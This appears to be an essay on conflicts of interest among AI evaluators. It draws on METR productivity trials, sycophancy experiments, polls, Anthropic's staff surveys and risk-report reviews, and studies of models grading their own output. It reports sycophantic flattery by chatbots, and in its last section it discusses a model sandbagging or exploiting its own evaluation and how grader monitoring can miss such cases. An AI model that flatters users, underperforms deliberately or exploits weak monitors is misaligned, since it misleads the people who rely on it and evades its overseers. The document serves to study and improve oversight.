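Rosenbaum's argument is less persuasive for AI oversight than for medicine. A drug that a doctor chose partly because of a lunch may still do her job of making patients better as well as its rival would. But an evaluator's job is to describe a model accurately, so she fails at it if her dependence on the model makes her account too favorable, even if the model never hurts anybody. Rosenbaum's warning about drawbacks still applies to both fields, especially where qualified people are scarce.

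### Seeing bias in other people

For *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), Michael Steinman and colleagues surveyed 105 trainee doctors about the influence of drug company promotions. Sixty-one percent said that promotions did not affect their own prescribing, but only 16% said the same of other doctors.

In a 2002 paper, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of common biases than the average American or their own classmates. They named this the bias blind spot. Part of the explanation is that people judge themselves and others by different evidence. Someone who wonders whether she is biased examines her own thoughts and finds only reasons that seem good to her. She can't examine another person's thoughts, so she looks at what that person stands to gain.

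Intelligence doesn't seem to help. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with greater cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. Warnings don't seem to help much either. Babcock and colleagues report that when the researchers who ran the motorcycle experiments told students about self-serving bias, the students expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune.

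The agents in the company valuation experiment were a little more self-aware. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the bias in their private valuations at 4.6 on average. But when Moore and colleagues asked how far their role had moved their estimates, the sellers' agents said about $0.9 million and the buyers' agents about $0.1 million, although the two groups' valuations were $7.8 million apart. So if an evaluator says that her reliance on a model might have affected her "a bit", her warning is useful but probably understates the effect.

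Bias that people don't notice in themselves is a problem for any rule that lets overseers decide whether to step aside. In 2004, Justice Antonin Scalia refused to recuse himself from a US Supreme Court case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, an old friend. The two had recently gone duck hunting in Louisiana, and Cheney had given Scalia a ride there on his official plane. Scalia wrote that the country was in deep trouble if people could reasonably think a justice "can be bought so cheap". That answers an accusation of bribery, but Moore and colleagues object that friendship could have influenced him without his noticing. If so, his confidence in his own honesty proves very little.

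Despite this blind spot, colleagues don't always judge an evaluator's bias better than she does. The students who expected bias only in their opponents were too generous to themselves, but a rival may also be too quick to see bias in an evaluator whose conclusions he dislikes. The evaluator often knows the most about her own AI use, but she is less well placed to decide how much those facts matter.

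### From lunches to coding tools

If meals worth less than $20 can influence doctors, the value of an AI tool could be enough to influence some evaluators. If a tool were 5% slower and an hour were worth $50, METR's lightest user of Claude Code would lose time worth $37.50 a month, and the heaviest user would lose $750. Both the 5% and the hourly rate are invented, but an evaluator's stake in a tool they use may not be small compared with a free lunch. The evaluator also benefits from the tool every working day, and in the medical studies repeated benefits were usually associated with larger effects.

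A doctor's free lunch is a gift from a particular person, and many people feel they ought to return a favor. Someone who pays the normal price for a subscription has no favor to return. Free tokens or early access from a company are much closer to the doctor's lunch, so the medical evidence counts more heavily against privileged access than against ordinary use.

People also learn about a tool's faults by using it, whereas doctors don't learn about a drug's faults by accepting a lunch from its maker. A programmer who has spent a weekend repairing an agent's mistakes may judge it more harshly than a stranger would. The doctors were also usually choosing between similar drugs, so they had little to lose by favoring one. But an evaluator who plays down a serious danger could lose her reputation, and the model may harm her too.

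The experiments also deliberately used cases without a clear answer. The law students argued an open legal question, and Moore and colleagues picked accounting problems that the official rules did not settle. A preference is much less likely to sway an evaluator who only has to count how many mathematics problems a model got right than one who must decide whether an odd passage in a transcript is a sign of deception, or whether a company's safety evidence is good enough.

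## How people judge AI tools they depend on

Studies of mock lawsuits and free lunches are only indirect evidence about an evaluator who uses Claude all day. Studies of AI users themselves have had mixed results. Users can badly misjudge what a tool does for them, but the most skeptical users in one survey worked for an organization that evaluates AI.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

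In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether AI tools sped up experienced programmers. It recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had spent an average of five years each on a large open-source project, whose code anyone can read and help improve.

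Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because developers listed the tasks before the random assignment, they couldn't make AI look good by using it to rush through extra, unimportant work.

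The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The researchers also asked outside experts to forecast the result and offered to pay more for accurate forecasts.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
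| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A job that took 100 minutes by hand would have taken 119 minutes with AI, and the developer would have believed afterward that it had taken 80.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. Screen recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, although Becker and colleagues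 found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

This doesn't prove that people overrate the tools they rely on, because the outside experts did none of the tasks, stood to earn money for accuracy, and were still further off than the developers. Some of the machine learning experts worked at AI companies, but the economists mostly came from universities and did no better. Probably almost everyone had heard that AI made programmers faster and believed it. More worrying for users, many hours of experience lowered the developers' estimate of the speedup only from 24% to 20%.

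When an evaluator estimates on a disclosure form how much slower she would work without a model, she could be wrong, and might even work faster without it. Her estimate is still useful, because someone who wrongly believes that a tool saves her a day a week has the same reason to protect it as someone who is right.

The slowdown is weak evidence about other work or newer tools. These projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them better than any model could. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also far behind the agents programmers use now, and METR's transcripts from January 2026 suggest that AI does save time, even after heavily discounting the estimates.

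### When developers refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. This time AI seemed to help. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use it, and the new ones took 4% less. Both differences could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

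METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even though METR was paying them and let them choose their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

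Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI would halve the time for four of them but make no difference to the other six. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, but can't tell by how much.

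METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

The best evidence that users overestimate AI comes from tools that are now well over a year old, and the same experiment has become much harder to run. Developers' refusals to work without AI do show how a large use stake feels to the user. One developer said that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. These refusals aren't evidence of bias, because refusing to give up a tool is sensible if the tool is as good as the user thinks.

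### What technical workers think AI is worth

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May 2026. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

In the survey, METR asked about speed and value separately. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but if the chart hardly matters to her project, the gain in value is small. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. On one version of the question, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

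METR suspects that the highest answers are too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two more. Another person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

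The survey also asked how much people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, or $2,900 for someone who earns $10,000 a month.

METR calls this weak evidence. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate each person's salary from their employer and location, and did only limited checks. The answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary. METR also points out that when an employee gets more done, most of the benefit goes to the employer, so the employee's willingness to pay is a poor guide to what the tool is worth.

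That last objection matters less for conflicts of interest, which depend on what the overseer personally stands to lose. A better reason to discount the 29% figure is that the question covered all AI tools at once, whereas an evaluator who lost only Claude could switch to a rival. The figure would be more relevant to an official deciding on a rule that restricted every major model.

Nobody in the survey had to follow through on their answers, either. METR suggests a future version in which some participants actually lose access for a month, which would give people a reason to think harder about their answers.

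### Why METR's own staff were more skeptical

METR's employees claimed smaller gains in value from AI than any other group in the survey. Respondents who used AI more tended to claim larger gains, and at least some METR staff use it very heavily, so their answers are the best sign so far that people can depend on AI without being easily impressed by it. METR offers four possible explanations for its employees' smaller claims.

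The explanation METR weakly favors is that its staff know about the 2025 trial and have lowered their estimates closer to the truth. If so, an oversight body could make its evaluators more accurate by showing them how wrong similar people have been. A general warning about bias did little to help the students in the motorcycle experiments, but METR's staff had a specific measurement of how far off other programmers' estimates were.

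Its staff may instead have given the trial's result too much weight. The trial tested early-2025 tools, and someone who still applies its result to the agents of 2026 will guess too low. In that case, the staff's greater skepticism would not have made them more accurate than other users.

METR's other two explanations concern its staff's work rather than their attitudes. The staff may do different work from the other respondents, of a kind that AI helps with less. They may also be less free to switch to work where AI helps a lot. Someone who has to finish a report on a particular model, for example, can't choose to build whatever her agents are good at, as a founder can. If either explanation is right, METR's staff gave lower answers because they gained less from AI.

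A fifth possibility is that AI enthusiasts were more willing to finish a long questionnaire about AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, compared with a much larger share of its own staff and their contacts. The outsiders in the sample may therefore be keener on AI than outsiders in general, which would make METR's staff look skeptical by comparison. Staff may also feel some loyalty to their employer's best-known finding, which would give them a small interest in being unimpressed by AI.

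The survey can't separate these explanations. People who doubt the time savings also may not be as skeptical about safety. An engineer could think that Claude saves her very little time and still be too quick to accept Anthropic's account of how it behaves.

### How people rate a model that flatters them

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was sycophantic, and people in its trial seemed to like it. Later controlled experiments have found the same preference.

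Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They instructed the chatbot to treat some participants' behavior as justified and the others' as unjustified.

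People who talked to the flattering version came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted its abilities about 8% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effect on ratings and trust did not differ significantly with how much people used AI, or with any other trait the researchers measured.

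Many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", but according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people who got the critical version used such words about equally often. Flattery didn't make the chatbot seem more objective, but people failed to notice that it was taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

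The comparison chatbot in the quarrel experiment told everyone they were in the wrong, so some of the gap may reflect a dislike of being scolded. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, addressed this weakness by including an ordinary chatbot. They used four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one given no special instructions, one told to be mildly agreeable, and one told to be strongly agreeable.

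All four did about equally well on neutral test questions. They differed when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

| Version of the model | Correct answers after repeated pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% |
| No special instructions | 60% |
| Mildly agreeable | 45% |
| Strongly agreeable | 9% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.7, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary model. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version and thought it less respectful. The two agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary model, perhaps because the ordinary model was already very agreeable. In tests where a neutral model would side with the user half the time, the ordinary model did so in 72% to 80% of cases.

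These participants talked about matters of opinion and never saw the factual test, so they were not choosing wrong answers over right ones. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, since the instructions changed its tone along with its willingness to disagree. In a separate task, 198 people used the models for feedback on their emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used.

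A model's pleasant manner can lead overseers to trust it before a formal review begins. An evaluator who has to decide whether the model's explanation of its own odd behavior is believable may be influenced more than she realizes by a year of agreeable conversations with it.

Naveed and Fain compared the ordinary model's feedback on the same piece of writing with and without the user's claim to have written it. When the feedback differed, it was warmer with the claim in about 80% of cases. An evaluator who asks a model to criticize her draft report on that model may therefore be told that the draft is excellent. The bias largely disappeared when users said they had not written the piece.

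### Whether heavy users want less regulation

Polls can show whether people who use AI a lot see its risks differently. One of the better polls, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July. The center recruits its panel by random sampling, so the results don't depend on who volunteers for online polls. Heavy users in the table had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and light users had used it less often.

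| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over the next ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| It will have a negative impact on education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| It will have a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| It will have a negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
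| The government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about AI overall, but just as worried as everyone else about jobs and privacy. They may see the same harms but weigh them against more benefits. If overseers are similar, heavy use would affect their general judgments, such as whether a model is acceptable, more than their answers to narrow questions about one risk.

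The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users on regulation is small and, with groups of this size, could be due to chance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the same question was 22 points. Heavy users were also less likely than non-users to think the government had gone too far. They were mostly more content with the way things were, though nearly two-thirds still wanted more regulation.

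In the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult asked people whether they would trust the head of an AI company or their member of Congress more on AI regulation. Among those who used AI several times a day, 44% chose the company head and 34% chose Congress. The Network presents this as the reverse of the public's view, which favors Congress by 34% to 26%.

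Heavy users had more faith in AI executives than the public did, but the same share of each group chose Congress. About 22% of heavy users were unsure, compared with 40% of the public, and a larger share siding with the company accounts for most of that difference. The Network released the poll on the day of its awards gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

A third poll, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, found little difference in worry. Among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all 5,154 adults surveyed. Daily users were more likely to say they understood the basics of how AI works (82%, compared with 59% of everyone), but they were barely better at judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%, when random guessing would score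 about 50%.

A quiz of general facts doesn't test whether someone can draw out a model's dangerous abilities, which is the skill evaluators need most. Still, an oversight body shouldn't take a candidate's confidence or hours of AI use as a sign that she knows how it works.

None of these polls can show whether using AI makes people favor it, because people who already like the technology are more likely to take it up and those who distrust it may stay away. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) found that users in an August 2024 survey were more optimistic than non-users, even after allowing for age, education, income and politics, but noted that use could lead to optimism or optimism to use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) instead uses people's concern about AI's effects on society to predict how often they use it.

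Following the same people over time would help show whether using AI makes people like it more. The Annenberg center interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both the spring and the summer of 2026, so researchers could check whether those who began to use AI more then grew fonder of it. That would still leave some doubt about the cause, because people might use AI more after coming to like it for some other reason.

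Members of the public are also a poor stand-in for evaluators. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both the public and AI researchers about AI that could have experiences of its own. Among the public, people who used AI more were more likely to want companies to build such systems and less likely to want a ban or to think the systems would be dangerous. Among the researchers, frequent use was associated with only one such view, support for developers trying to build them. People who know a lot about AI may have firmer reasons for their opinions than how often they use it.

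### Names and labels

If people trust a product they use, its name alone might change how they judge it. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which 801 people read advice about a quarrel. AI wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some readers that a person had written it.

Readers rated the same text higher when they thought a human had written it. On a seven-point scale, labeling it as human-written raised quality ratings by about 0.6 points and trust in the adviser's honesty and good intentions by even more. But the label made no significant difference to how much the advice swayed them. Flattery convinced people that they were in the right about as much when they thought it came from a machine, even though they trusted it less.

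The label in that experiment distinguished humans from machines, and a company's name might have a weaker or stronger effect. Even so, the result suggests being cautious about relying on an evaluator's stated distrust, because she may say she is skeptical of everything Claude writes and still be persuaded by it.

A model might also favor its own developer, which could bias the work of overseers who use it even if they had no stake themselves. In the simulated ranking companies described earlier, Claude preferred the model that had learned from Claude's answers, but that preference was about writing style, not policy. An overseer could test for favoritism by asking Claude to assess a proposed rule that would burden Anthropic, then asking again with OpenAI's name in place of Anthropic's, and repeating both requests with ChatGPT. If each model objected more when its own developer was the target,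 she would know not to use either one to analyze rules that affect its developer.

The developers, survey respondents and volunteers in these studies were not deciding whether an AI system was acceptable, so their answers are weak evidence about official decisions. Researchers could test overseers with a similar swap. They could give practicing evaluators the same ambiguous transcripts, tell half of the evaluators that the model was Claude and the rest that it was ChatGPT, and ask whether the model had deceived its user. Suppose heavy Claude users saw deception in 50% of the transcripts labeled Claude and 60% of those labeled ChatGPT, while heavy ChatGPT users showed the reverse. Claude's reputation couldn't explain that pattern, because it would affect both groups alike. The most likely cause would be attachment to a familiar tool, and the ten-point gap would be a first estimate of the size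 of its effect.

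## Company staff and evaluators who work with the model under review

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its own employees whether a new Claude model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, and their answers help the company decide. Those employees use Claude in their work, and most of them probably own shares in the company.

Anthropic turned to surveys because its tests had become too easy. Under its safety policy at the time, a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would have reached a stricter safety level, ASL-4. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the tests for them to rule this out. With one experimental setup, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours.

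### What Anthropic asked its staff

The surveys covered how much more productive employees felt with AI and whether the model could replace a junior colleague. The productivity gains employees reported rose quickly.

| Model | Who answered | How many times more productive they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 employees, described as power users | Median 2, mean over 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
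| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 people | Geometric mean about 4 |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff who voted in informal Slack polls | Average about 12 |

These averages aren't strictly comparable, because a geometric mean gives less weight to a few very high answers. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff voted in the Slack polls with emoji and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The LessWrong user Wunan quotes Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who suspected that the Opus 4.5 figures were inflated and complained that Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

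Anthropic relied mainly on the question about replacing a colleague. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around the model. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

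Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. After sending them follow-up messages, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

That summary was wrong about one of them, who never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a no and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

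Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. If one of the other 11 respondents had misread the question and meant to give a more worrying answer, Anthropic would not have found out. METR called the follow-ups a minor issue. It saw only summaries of them and found no reason there to suspect strong pressure.

The survey's wording may also have nudged people toward reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and staff read in the opening that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

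In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release based on an employee survey after its tests could no longer rule out the higher level. But he thought the release was correct and that other companies' systems were worse. Anthropic can fairly argue that once the tests stop being informative, the people who work with a model every day know the most about where it fails. Anthropic also privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on the model's internal use, which METR counted as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower.

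METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mostly because of evidence from outside the company. METR's own evaluations supported this conclusion, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report.

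More fundamentally, METR doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because of the results of its 2025 trial. It also thought Anthropic was asking about the wrong danger, because AI that ran all the experiments could speed up research enormously even if humans still chose the direction. METR suggested more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option such as "Very unlikely (below 1%)". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of all this criticism but did not.

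### Enthusiasm and the wish to release

An employee's stakes could bias her answer either way. If she loves working with Claude, she may overestimate what it can do and say it could replace a researcher, but if she wants the company to release the model soon, she has a reason to say it couldn't. Owning shares in the company could also bias her either way, since investors may be impressed by a model powerful enough to cross a threshold.

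These biases may not cancel out, because they can affect different steps of the same decision. With Mythos Preview, staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold, before the company's overall progress doubled. Outside estimates of the necessary gain were closer to five- to eightfold. So even if staff had overstated their productivity, the company could still have underestimated how close it was to doubling its pace.

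The two sides may have meant different things by productivity. The outside estimates assume that AI speeds up everything an employee does, including meetings and thinking, whereas Anthropic's respondents may have had only some of their tasks in mind. Suppose AI makes 80% of someone's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. Ten hours of work now takes her 2 hours 40 minutes, so she is less than four times as fast. Her experiments may also have to wait for a training run that takes as long as it did before.

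Anthropic had another reason to think the threshold was still some way off. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that Anthropic accepted that its models had begun to improve faster by the time of Mythos Preview, but attributed this to human research advances. METR later found some support for this view, judging that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

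### METR's look at the private evidence

Anthropic later adopted a threshold based on the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version that took effect in July 2026. A model crosses it when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
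- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a confidential version, which was less certain. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

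An outsider with only the public report could not have seen how close the model was to the threshold. This is a conflict of interest as well as a secrecy problem, because the company that chose how to describe that distance would also have to act if the model crossed the threshold.

METR's access to the evidence varied between its reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their draft.

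The assessment of research acceleration was much more extensive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks, ending in late October, and required the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff. The team held about 15 interviews at Anthropic, which provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

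METR's headline estimate that the pace had doubled applied only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark part of the estimate came from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

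METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This counts a little against the suspicion that they found what they were looking for.

Anthropic kept control of important parts of METR's review. It could turn down requests for data, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It also redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he argued, as the company did, that publishing the details could help competitors.

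That is a serious reason, since helping competitors speed up could make AI more dangerous. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive is behind a redaction. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions in exchange for having the report and wanted Congress to obtain the full version. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

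The METR evaluator who had been in talks with Anthropic about a job received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. The review was a sensible safeguard, although a reviewer may not notice that a conflicted colleague left out a test.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works for METR but had no part in the assessment, thought on November 6 that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

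Anthropic's policy counts expected acceleration, so the company could make this announcement without conceding that METR was right about its July models. METR's published criticism may have led the company to announce sooner. The listing may also have given it a financial reason to admit, rather than deny, that a model had crossed a safety threshold, because a company that hides an important fact from investors can face lawsuits.

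### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) provides a measure that depends less on how productive OpenAI's employees feel. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

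It is easier to check whether a task is finished than whether a researcher is four times as productive. But an agent's success rate still depends on which tasks employees give it. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If staff give it equal numbers of each, it will complete 50%. If they learn its limits and give it four easy tasks for every hard one, it will complete 68%, even though the agent hasn't improved.

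OpenAI's measure also can't show how fast the company as a whole is progressing, which is what Anthropic's threshold is about. OpenAI's employees have much the same stakes as Anthropic's, so an outsider would still need to check how they estimated task length and decided whether an agent had succeeded.

### Whether safety staff should own shares

Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Suppose one of its safety employees owns $2 million of stock and must decide whether to recommend delaying a model, which would lower the share price by 2%. The delay would cost her $40,000. In this invented example, her holding is more than 130 times the $15,000 of stock that a US official may own in a company while working on a matter that involves it.

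People who want safety staff to give up their shares also worry that shares give an employer power over them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he expected to lose shares he had already earned. He put their value at about 85% of his family's net worth, and few people would risk that much to stay free to criticize a former employer. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares.

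Those who defend letting safety staff own shares point out that shares are a large part of the pay at AI companies. If safety staff couldn't have any, the best researchers might choose to work on making models more capable instead. Replacing the shares with cash would be expensive for a young company, and its safety staff would still have salaries, careers and friendships to protect. Wealth can also make people more independent, since someone who has sold a few million dollars of stock can afford to resign in protest.

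Shareholders lose money if their company causes a disaster, which gives them a reason to be cautious, but that incentive is weaker for rare catastrophes than for frequent, moderate harms. If a delay is certain to lower the share price by 2%, while an immediate release carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the company, an investor who cares only about expected value would prefer the release, even though the public might find that risk unacceptable.

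Anthropic already accepts part of the case against equity. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, have no financial stake in the company. McCandlish, a co-founder, presumably owns a large stake. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken the personal incentive, but donors can still care a lot about how much they have to give.

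The case for barring share ownership is strongest for the few people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For outside audits, Brundage and colleagues would similarly ban only the lead auditor from holding direct equity. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings but has no say over its release could keep her shares with much less risk.

### When Claude helps to evaluate Claude

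AI companies produce far more test transcripts than people can read, so they use models to grade them. For its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests for dangerous capabilities. It used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for signs that Opus had refused a task or deliberately done badly. A researcher then read the transcripts Sonnet flagged.

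Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could exploit this arrangement, but thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk that its models might act against human wishes.

Outside evaluators also use AI from the companies they assess. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published an estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers and noted that Claude had checked the math but no other person had. During its November assessment, METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis, so Claude probably helped analyze the evidence about its own developer.

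A grader shows self-preference when it gives its own output higher scores than equally good output from other models. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) compared nine AI graders' scores with human experts' ratings of more than 5,000 answers, to separate favoritism from real differences in quality. Some graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically overrated their own answers. They also overrated answers from other models in the same family, which is a reason for caution in using one Claude model to grade another.

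A model can favor its own text without anything like loyalty. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that model graders overrate text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text tends to be predictable to it. Hiding the author's name is therefore not enough to prevent the bias, because the style of the text remains. Newer models may show this bias more or less strongly.

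In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used problems with known answers, such as mathematics and coding tasks. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better. But when a strong model got a problem wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its wrong answer to a correct one. Having the model reason at length before choosing reduced this error.

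Evaluators can score problems like these automatically, without using a model as the grader. Judging whether a transcript shows deception is harder. For that, they can use a grader model from a different company and compare a sample of its scores with human scores. The sample should include transcripts that the grader marked as harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 transcripts show deliberate underperformance, and the grader flags 20 of those and nothing else. A researcher who reads only the flagged transcripts will miss the other ten. If she also reads 100 of the remaining 980, chosen at random, she has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one.

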